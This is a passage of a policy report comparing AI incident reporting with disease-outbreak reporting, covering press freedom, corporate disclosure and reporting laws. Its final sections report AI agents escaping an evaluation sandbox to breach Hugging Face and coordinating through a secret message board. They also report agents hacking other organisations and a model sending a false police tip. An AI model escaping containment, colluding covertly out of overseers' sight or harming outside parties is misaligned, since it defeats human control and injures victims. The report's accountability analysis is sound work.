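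Press freedom alone can't explain the raw counts. China had more than twice as many entries as India in the AIAAIC repository, although Reporters Without Borders ranked it 178th of 180 countries in its 2025 press freedom index and India 151st. The index relies on experts' assessments of politics, law, economics, culture and journalists' safety, according to CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology. China has a very large AI industry, and foreign reporters write about it. Some of the Chinese entries may also concern products that caused problems abroad.

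Press freedom may affect which incidents a country's record contains more than how many. An Egyptian editor risks little by reporting a fake video of an actress, but more by reporting that police software identified the wrong man. Some forms of censorship may also work better than others. PDRI-DevLab's *Press Freedom and Reporting on Corruption* (2025) tracked domestic news in 62 developing countries month by month. New laws meant to intimidate journalists were not associated with a significant short-term fall in coverage of corruption. Changes to media regulators were more closely linked to such a fall.

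The effect of internet access on reporting is even harder to study for AI incidents than for disease outbreaks. Cholera spreads without the internet, so more internet users mainly means more people who can report an outbreak. With AI, it also means more people exposed to harm, because more people talk to chatbots and scammers have more targets.

Studying reporting lags would avoid much of this problem. For incidents with a known date, a researcher could measure the days until the first report in the AIID and fit the McAlarnen model to those lags, adding the year and the type of harm as variables. This would not require an estimate of AI use. But the researcher would have to look for earlier reports in local languages, or the lag would partly measure how long a story took to reach the English-language press. The study would still miss incidents that were never reported.

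It would also help to separate foreign coverage from domestic. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025), which covers disasters and terrorist attacks, looks at events in countries with low press freedom and distinguishes those reported by media in free countries from those reported by media in other unfree countries. The same distinction for AI incidents would show how often foreign media report what the local press does not. Published indices are a better source of press freedom scores than language models. Loaiza (2025) found that six popular models rated between 71% and 93% of countries as less free than experts did, with the largest errors for the freest countries.

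### How harms surface under a controlled press

Xinjiang, in western China, is probably the best-documented case of state harm involving automated systems under a controlled press. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch described the platform in February 2018, using interviews and government procurement notices. In 2019 it published an analysis of the police's mobile app, which specialists had reverse-engineered to see what information officers collected.

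Later that year the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents known as the China Cables. According to one document, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and criminally detained another 706. These figures became public 29 months after that week.

The information came out through people who had left, public tenders, an app outsiders could obtain, and a leak. None of these routes is dependable, and they tend to expose a system rather than the individual harms it causes. A detainee can report that the police came, but she can seldom say that a computer had picked her name. A database that counts events might record the whole affair as one entry or a handful, though it involved thousands of people.

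Foreign researchers and international bodies can bring out harms in more open countries too. CIPESA's *Kenya Doesn’t Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap* reports that Odanga Madung, investigating for Mozilla, the American organisation behind the Firefox browser, found in 2022 that TikTok's recommendations had spread election disinformation in Kenya. Police can also bring out harms. INTERPOL (2026) surveyed 36 African member countries and linked AI to 55% of reported cybercrime on the continent. AIM's entry for that report, the OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), puts the losses at $484 million. In a count of entries, the report counts as one, as does a single fake video of a singer.

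A drawback of relying on outsiders is that they choose what to look at. An interview in CIVICUS Lens' *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026) calls on donors and the states that export surveillance technology to help pay for independent monitoring in Africa. Coverage would then depend less on what outsiders happen to look at, if governments let the monitors work.

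### Free but poor media

A country can have a good press freedom score and hardly any recorded AI incidents, because its press may lack the money to investigate them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a well-funded but censored press investigates 30% of AI harms and publishes 15% of what it finds, while a poorly funded but free press investigates 5% and publishes 90%. Both publish 4.5% of all harms. If all censorship ended, the well-funded press would publish 30% and the poorly funded one 5%.

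Many AI failures are harder for reporters to find than disease outbreaks. A reporter can write up a cholera outbreak after visiting a clinic. To show that a lender's software treats one district unfairly, she would need hundreds of decisions, someone who can analyse them, and probably months of nearly full-time work. CIPESA points out that most Kenyans encounter AI simply by scrolling through a feed, but it took a researcher with foreign backing to find out what the feed was doing.

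The press freedom indices only partly separate the freedom of the press from its finances. The Freedom House scores that McAlarnen and colleagues used covered the economic environment of the press as well as its legal and political environment. Some of the effect of press freedom in their model may therefore come from newspapers being able to pay their staff.

Internet access can make up for a lack of journalists when victims know what happened to them. Someone who has lost money to a voice-cloning scam can post a warning the same day. Internet access helps much less when victims don't know what happened, as with a farmer whose name a ministry's software has dropped from a subsidy list without notice.

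## Whether governments and companies cannot report or do not want to

Researchers who study late outbreak reports distinguish lack of capacity, where a government cannot find or report an outbreak, from lack of will, where it knows of one but does not report it. The two look the same from outside, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by asking officials, comparing countries that had more or less to lose from reporting, and checking whether reporting changed when the consequences of reporting changed.

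### What outbreak officials say

*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 graduates and trainees of field epidemiology programmes and interviewed 16 of them. The respondents worked in 19 countries and territories, mostly in government health offices. They rated how much each barrier on a list affected reporting.

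| Barrier | High impact | Some impact | No impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough staff | 50% | 32% | 13% |
| Lack of surveillance resources | 48% | 39% | 11% |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 43% | 34% | 20% |
| Fear of media exposure | 41% | 43% | 13% |
| Pressure not to report | 39% | 30% | 23% |
| Fear of economic damage | 36% | 43% | 18% |

Shortages ranked first, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is only eight people. One interviewee had investigated a cholera outbreak that a tourist town did not want to declare. Another described a province that blocked a hospital's report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because a new disease would have made trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. In both cases the people who held back the report were well below the level of government that deals with the WHO, and in the second they weren't worried about foreign trade.

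The sample is small and not random. Only 14 of the 27 programmes and networks that the researchers approached forwarded the survey, and about half of the respondents worked in India, Bangladesh or Cambodia. Officials may also find it easier to complain about staffing than about a cover-up by their superiors, even anonymously.

### SARS and Omicron

China's Ministry of Health reported 300 cases and five deaths from SARS to the WHO on 11 February 2003. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002, 87 days earlier. Later in February, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to residents and international travellers. According to McAlarnen and colleagues, SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion.

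SARS is the standard example of concealment, but not all of the 87-day reporting delay can count as concealment. Nobody knew in November that the disease was new, and Guangdong probably had influenza at the same time. China gave influenza as its explanation when the WHO asked in December. Ignorance was a much weaker excuse by the time officials had counted 300 cases. The dates alone don't show when officials began withholding what they knew.

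China had reason to fear losing tourists if it reported the outbreak. Its hotels lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, and visits to Beijing's main sights fell by as much, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. WHO travel advice probably caused part of the fall, but many people stayed away on their own. A country that reported a frightening disease would therefore lose tourists even if every other government kept its borders open.

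South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, 15 days after a laboratory had collected the earliest confirmed sample. Within two days Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. From 29 November the United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries, although the WHO advised against such bans. Dutch health officials then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

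The ministry's point was reasonable, but Omicron is not evidence that fear of bans keeps countries quiet, because South Africa reported anyway. It would have gained little by staying silent, since laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong found the variant at about the same time. The chance of exposure, q in the inequality given earlier, was therefore close to 1. A government that believes nobody else is looking would estimate a lower q and have more reason to stay silent. Nobody seems to have measured whether the bans made other countries slower to report later variants.

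### Why states close their borders against advice

The first international sanitary conference met in 1851 to coordinate action on cholera without closing trade routes. According to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, it began a system that rests on two principles: states should notify others of disease, and health measures should harm trade as little as possible. The second principle tends to fail in an emergency. Every government gains in the long run if none imposes barriers, because outbreaks then become known sooner, but once an outbreak has started, each government has a reason to impose its own.

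Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments impose barriers against the WHO's advice for "political cover". A ban lets a government point to something it did if the disease later arrives and people die. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 of the WHO's 193 member states imposed barriers against its advice, and Mexico lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring. Jordan banned fresh pork from the United States and made sure the press knew, although it had been importing only trivial amounts of American pork, all of it frozen or heat-treated and therefore not covered by the ban.

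If governments impose bans for political cover, the most likely to do so should be those that depend on voters and doubt that their health systems could cope. Worsnop tested this with a logistic regression on all 193 states, treating a country's health system as strong if it had a laboratory able to diagnose influenza A. Among fairly democratic countries, those with weak systems were 28 percentage points more likely to impose barriers. The model's estimated chance was 38% for El Salvador and 10% for Colombia, which was equally democratic but had better laboratories. Democracies with weak systems also acted faster, and on any given day were about five times as likely to impose a ban as democracies with strong ones. Worsnop takes this speed as a sign that they were anticipating public anger rather than responding to it.

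This explains the response to Omicron less well. Some of the first governments to close their borders in 2021 were rich democracies with excellent laboratories, where Worsnop's model predicts restraint. One difference may be how much the bans hurt people at home. In 2009, 42 of the 47 states restricted imports of animals or meat, and Colombia dropped the idea after its pork industry objected. A ban on visitors from southern Africa hurts few voters in Britain. Governments may still have wanted political cover in both cases, since about 70% of Americans wanted tighter borders during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. But a good health system evidently doesn't remove that motive.

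### Comparing countries with more and less to lose

In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop found that between 1996 and 2014, states took longer to report outbreaks if they were more exposed to trade or if their governments faced more domestic opposition. Part of the data came from Kluberg and colleagues. The findings suggest that lack of capacity does not fully explain late reports. If it did, countries with equally good surveillance would report equally fast, however much trade each stood to lose.

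The result about opposition is compatible with the finding that outbreaks become public sooner where the press is free, even though countries with strong oppositions often have free presses too. A government has more reason to hide bad news when an opposition can exploit it, but a free press makes hiding it harder.

These studies can show that fear of losses and delay go together, but not that one causes the other. Surveillance is hard to measure, and if weaknesses that the measures miss are more common in trading countries, inability to report could look like unwillingness. Small states that depend on tourism, for example, may lack laboratories as well as fear losing visitors. The studies also undercount unwillingness because, like the McAlarnen data, they leave out outbreaks that a government hid permanently, which are the clearest cases of it.

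Splitting the delay into time to discovery and time to disclosure only partly solves the first problem. Poor laboratories should mostly slow discovery, and unwillingness should mostly slow disclosure, but a government that doesn't want to know about an outbreak will also discover it late. A public report may also have to wait on technical work. Kluberg and colleagues point out that the WHO generally needs both laboratory confirmation and the national authorities' consent before it verifies an outbreak. The same few weeks can therefore include both kinds of delay.

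### Preparedness, politics and how deadly the disease is

Besides media bias, Meadows and colleagues measured each country's capacity with an epidemic preparedness index, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers the health system, infrastructure, institutions, public communication and finances. A score 10 points higher was associated with 48% higher odds that a case reached the official count. Preparedness and media bias each remained associated with those odds when the model included both.

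The next table shows how the two combine by applying the published coefficients to invented countries and to two diseases, neither of them sexually transmitted. "Biased" media score 1 on the scale from 0 to 4, and "balanced" media score 4.

| Country | Cases counted if the disease kills 1% | Cases counted if it kills 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness 30, biased media | 1% | 13% |
| Preparedness 80, biased media | 6% | 48% |
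| Preparedness 30, balanced media | 4% | 37% |
| Preparedness 80, balanced media | 19% | 78% |

Better preparedness alone raises the share of mild cases counted from 1% to 6%. More balanced media alone raise it to 4%, and the two together raise it to 19%. The severity of the disease affects the share counted more than either factor alone. With biased media, the least prepared country counts 13% of cases of the deadly disease, while the well-prepared country counts 6% of mild cases. AI incident records probably have the same slant towards dramatic harms.

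These percentages come from a regression on 112 estimates, and their exact values are not very reliable. The researchers also applied recent preparedness scores to estimates from as far back as 1971. The effects of individual political factors are even less clear, because these factors tend to occur together. Corruption, censorship and internet filtering each predicted under-reporting when Meadows and colleagues tested them one at a time, but the only political factor in the final model was media bias, which may stand in for the others. The study gives fairly good reason to think that politics matters in addition to capacity, but it does not show that any particular government knew about its missing cases.

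### A penalty, then a reward

Comparisons between countries can mislead because the countries may also differ in other ways. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) instead looked at what happened in the same countries when the consequences of reporting changed, using the meningitis cases that 54 African countries reported to the WHO between 1966 and 2002.

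The first change gave governments a reason not to report meningitis cases. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require that all pilgrims be vaccinated against meningitis, a change the researchers date to 1988. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims from poor countries could afford. Saudi officials did not enforce the rule strictly, but they reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was common, so a government that reported cases could expect stricter enforcement against its pilgrims.

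The second change gave countries an incentive to report cases. After a large epidemic in 1996, the WHO set up an international group that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show weekly cases in a district had passed a set threshold. The group had distributed close to 30 million doses by the time of the study.

For each year, Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether a country reported any cases and whether that had changed since the year before. They did the same for measles, since neither policy affected the consequences of reporting it. The table shows how each period's yearly trend differed from the trend in 1980–1987, in percentage points of the 54 countries. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

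| Period | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the pilgrim rule (1989–1995) | −5.0* | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| After the vaccine supply (1997–2002) | +6.2* | −0.4 | +6.6* |

A fall of 5 points a year is a net loss of about 2.7 countries a year, or about 19 over the seven years. The number of reported cases did not fall significantly, which suggests that the countries that stopped reporting had few cases. Most of them were outside the "meningitis belt", a band of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Laxminarayan and colleagues think that a country outside the belt could have claimed to be free of the disease, but that Saudi Arabia would not have believed the same claim from a country inside it. After 1996, reporting again changed most in countries outside the belt.

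Of all these studies, this one best separates unwillingness to report from inability to report. Laboratories don't usually get worse for seven years and then suddenly recover, and they are even less likely to do so for meningitis alone. If the pilgrim rule had prevented outbreaks, reports should also have dropped in the countries with the most cases, and subsidised vaccine should have reduced reports rather than increased them.

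Other explanations remain, and the researchers warn that a study like this cannot prove causation. The WHO standardised its method for reporting meningitis when it began supplying vaccine, so part of the later rise may come from better procedures. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, where the rise was smaller. The epidemics could also explain the decline. Returning pilgrims may have caused a few cases in countries where the disease was rare, and those countries would have dropped out of the data once the cases stopped, even if nobody was hiding cases. Measles reports can't rule this out. But the decline went on until 1995, a long time for one outbreak to fade.

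The evidence is stronger for the reward than for the penalty. With measles as the comparison, the fall after the pilgrim rule is no longer significant at the 5% level, while the rise after the vaccine supply clearly is. Epidemiologists surveyed by Talwar and colleagues also favored rewards. 45% thought that rewarding people who report would have a high impact, while only 20% thought that punishing people who don't report would.

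### What AI companies stand to lose

A company that runs a model usually knows a good deal about the model's failures, so lack of capacity is a less convincing excuse for it than for an underfunded health ministry. Companies have reason to keep quiet because, as McGregor points out, a frank account of a failure can become evidence against them. They also risk regulatory fines. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and Britain's regulator Ofcom can fine online services up to 10%.

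Cruise, which operated robotaxis in San Francisco, was able to report a crash in full but did not. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal safety regulator, although it had video. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report. Investigators could establish the omission only because a law required a report and other people had seen the crash.

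*Whose Risks Count?* cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. This gives companies a reason to warn investors in general terms beforehand, but not to announce a particular failure afterwards.

### What companies tell their investors

*Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, measures how far companies disclose the types of risk involved in AI incidents, before and after the incidents occur. The researchers merged records from the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC into 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filings from both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into the same 24 types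 of risk, and the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that incident's type of risk in either filing.

For half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. When a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it usually left the passage about it unchanged after the incident or made unrelated changes. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

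Disclosure has grown greatly since ChatGPT appeared, but only for some harms. The table shows the share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing.

| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents | Incidents since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that fail, make errors or suffer attacks | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance or concentrated power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

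The gap also appears within individual companies, so differences between companies don't explain it. Alphabet had warned in advance of the type of risk behind 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. For Microsoft the figures were 60% and none, and for Meta 61% and 4%. This comparison serves roughly the same purpose as measles in the meningitis study, since the same lawyers write the same filings and only the kind of harm differs. The researchers' explanation is that a failed product costs the company money, while a harm spread across the public rarely gives any one person a legal claim.

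One example from outside the English-speaking world is Turkey, where changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention such a risk in its filings before or after.

Companies seem not to have disclosed the 950 incidents mostly because nobody required them to and they had nothing to gain from it. This is neither inability nor quite unwillingness, and it may be the most common reason of the three. American law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad search result is trivial to a company of Alphabet's size. Inability is not a good explanation, because the companies almost certainly knew about incidents that newspapers had covered. The 950 are not evidence of cover-ups either, since every incident in the study was already public. For the same reason, the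 study can't show how many others companies have kept to themselves.

The study also provides the least information about the harms that dominate records from Africa. Misuse by malicious people, including deepfakes and scams, makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because many records name no company. When scammers run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, Meta may never learn who lost money, and American law largely shields it from liability for what others post. The study also omits OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X because they did not file with the commission. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

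No one has run a test like the meningitis one on AI companies, comparing reporting before and after the consequences of reporting changed. Researchers could in principle treat the March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google as a penalty and look for a fall in reporting. But companies have reported only 33 of their own incidents in more than ten years, about three a year, which is too few for a fall to be noticeable. A law that protected companies from the consequences of early reports would make a better experiment, since a rise from three a year would be easy to see.

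### What governments stand to lose

Governments may have several motives for not reporting AI incidents. A state that promotes its own AI industry may not want to publicise that industry's failures. One competing for data centres may fear scaring off investors, and a defence ministry won't readily describe how a targeting system went wrong. There is hardly any evidence on how often governments withhold reports for these reasons.

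The best-documented case of official concealment is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme. From 2015 it calculated welfare debts automatically by averaging people's yearly income over fortnights, and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. The scheme used simple automation, not what is now sold as AI. A royal commission found in 2023 that a government department had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began, and that officials later misled the ombudsman who was investigating it. Their motives were largely domestic, since they had a budget saving and their ministers to protect. Australia has a free press, well-staffed ministries and an active opposition, so even together these are not enough to make a government report its own failures promptly.

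No state appears to have faced anything like the Omicron travel bans for reporting an AI incident. Governments do restrict AI products, however. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Australia barred it from government devices. Both acted on their own privacy and security concerns, not on a report from China. A ban on a foreign app is easy to impose and visible, much like Jordan's ban on pork it did not import, so governments may well be acting partly to protect themselves from criticism here too.

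The parallel with disease could become closer if the United States or China reported a dangerous failure in a model built by one of its companies and other countries responded by refusing that company's products. The government would then learn, as South Africa had reason to in 2021, that reporting can bring penalties. But most countries import their most capable AI, so a foreign boycott of the supplier would do them little harm, though they might still worry about upsetting the supplier. Fear of foreign barriers is probably a minor reason for silence in the countries with the fewest records, and Worsnop's findings on trade are less relevant to them than the example of the provincial official who didn't want chikungunya in his area.

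## Whether reports from AI developers can fill the gap

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve the same few models to customers in most of the world, and they usually have records of the conversations, whatever the language. Reports from a handful of companies could therefore substitute for reports from many countries.

Reports from AI developers could provide both warnings about flaws and counts of failures. One report is enough for a warning, because a flaw that someone finds in Brazil is presumably also present when the model runs in Laos. Counts are much harder to get, because a developer has to search its records for failures in every language and then report what it finds.

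Aviation offers some support for relying on a few well-placed reporters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, with at least ten others contributing. However, pilots usually know when they have hit an animal, while many AI failures look like ordinary output until someone acts on them.

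### What the EU and American states require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, roughly those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period that ends in August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

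Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Reports go to the authority of the member state where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026. But in May, according to TechStory, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to delay several deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028. If the delay covers Article 73, as seems likely, the part of the Act that most directly covers everyday harms is not yet in force.

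Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A lender's biased software could meet this definition in Portugal but probably not in Senegal, since EU law doesn't govern loans there, and under Article 73 there would be no member state to report to.

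California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition of an incident (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

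Three of the four parts of that definition require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that this harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators' changes included limiting some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

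Little of what companies report will reach the public, since authorities in the EU, California and New York don't have to publish it. Large developers in California must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share information with foreign governments that sign confidentiality agreements. This could in principle allow a Kenyan regulator, though not a journalist, to learn about an incident.

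### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Mengesha and colleagues overlooked Vietnam when they listed the places with AI-specific reporting duties in May 2026. Vietnam's AI law had taken effect on 1 March, and Article 12 requires developers, providers, deployers and users to notify the authorities of a serious incident, according to the translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law's definition of a serious incident includes events that only risk significant harm, so it covers some near misses.

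A decree in force since 1 May sets the deadlines. Providers and deployers of any AI system must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days otherwise, and a follow-up within 15 days, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). On paper, this is the broadest reporting duty, because it applies to a local bank's chatbot as well as to ChatGPT, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model.

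It is too early to say whether anyone will use Vietnam's reporting system. As of 5 June, the government had not launched the online portal through which people are supposed to report, or announced a formal alternative. It is also unclear whether the government will publish the reports. Article 8 says that the portal will receive serious incident reports, but it is to disclose only details of AI systems, the results of conformity assessments and penalties. Vietnam's press is among the least free in the world, so publishing the reports could add a great deal to what outsiders know.

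South Korea is harder to judge. Its AI law took effect on 22 January 2026 and places safety duties on operators of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley (2026). Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft rules from September 2025 that would require a report within seven days of a serious incident. But as of 24 August 2026, the ministry had not adopted the notice on how to carry out the safety duties. On that date, the industry group BSA asked the ministry to wait until work on revising the wider law was finished (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026).

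Whether China belongs on the list depends on what counts as an AI incident. Wei and Heim included it in July 2025 because its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the government. That could be instructions for a bomb, but it could equally be criticism of the Communist Party. Companies that report such content are telling a censor what a model said, which may have nothing to do with anyone being harmed.

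China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since 1 November 2025, set shorter deadlines. A company must report a significant incident within four hours, or within one hour if it runs critical infrastructure, and must send a full account within 30 days of the incident's end. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* explains that the rules cover harm to networks, information systems and data, whatever the cause. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company and the break-in was serious enough, the company would have to report it as operator of the damaged network, but the agent's developer would not. The rules don't cover fraud against individuals, so they exclude most voice-clone scams.

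China also has an official guide from September 2025 for handling incidents in generative AI services. It sorts them into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide recommends practices but adds no legal duties.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline for the first report |
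|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU, Article 73 (probably delayed) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Normally 15 days |
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
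| Vietnam | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Serious incidents | 72 hours or five working days |
| China, cybersecurity | Network operators | Significant harm to networks or data | Four hours, or one for critical infrastructure |

None of these rules appears to require developers to report how many failures occurred in each language or country. Even full compliance would produce only reports of individual events, mostly severe ones, with no count of more common failures.

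### How the Hugging Face breach became known

The breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an early test of the American and European laws. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, which had escaped from an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one.

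The public therefore first heard about the breach from the victim. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face is an AI company whose staff know what an automated attack looks like. A provincial hospital might not have noticed the attack, or might have blamed ordinary hackers for the damage.

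California received no mandatory report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth part of the definition could have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

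Arnold and Llerena think each of these elements is open to dispute. Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest element to meet, because the damage was small and the link to a future disaster was indirect. They object that officials would need a detailed report to settle these points, but under the law officials get that report only after the points are settled.

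The outcome was better in Europe, where OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it isn't clear that the law required it to. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. Fischer and Presta think the incident arguably fell outside the legal definition, because it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious damage to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

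There is also a gap for unreleased models. Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI may have reported anyway because it has signed a voluntary code of practice that sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

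The AI Office then used its new powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic, after it judged what they had volunteered about their agents' break-ins to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. By late August, the Commission had also sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). A regulator with this power can look for incidents that companies have left out, but few governments outside Europe could make OpenAI answer such a request.

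METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI research organisations, provided much of the public detail in a report published in late August. They found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had discovered a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and that some 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. GovAI points out that EU law would not have required an independent investigation.

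### Delays in other cases

Several other incidents came to light in 2026 only after a long delay. The table draws on Mission Local, Fischer and Presta, and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| Incident | How it came out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters linked them to OpenAI in September |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI told the government a month after discovering it |
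| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google told the public after nearly two months, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

OpenAI reported the Australian breach by emailing a general public inbox, and later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation. Australia is rich, English-speaking and an American ally, so a smaller country could hardly count on being told sooner.

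In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything had happened. California's deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so such a deadline would have shortened only the last week or two. This weakens the claim that developers already have the information. They have records, but somebody has to search them, and nobody found the tip for about two months, even though it was in English.

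The victims named in these cases are in the United States, Germany and Australia. This may be because most of the websites that agents deal with are in those countries. It may also be because organisations elsewhere haven't noticed intrusions, or because no journalist has asked a company about them. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without access to the companies' records.

### American steps in October 2026

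In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. No federal law clearly requires companies to report model breakouts, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't.

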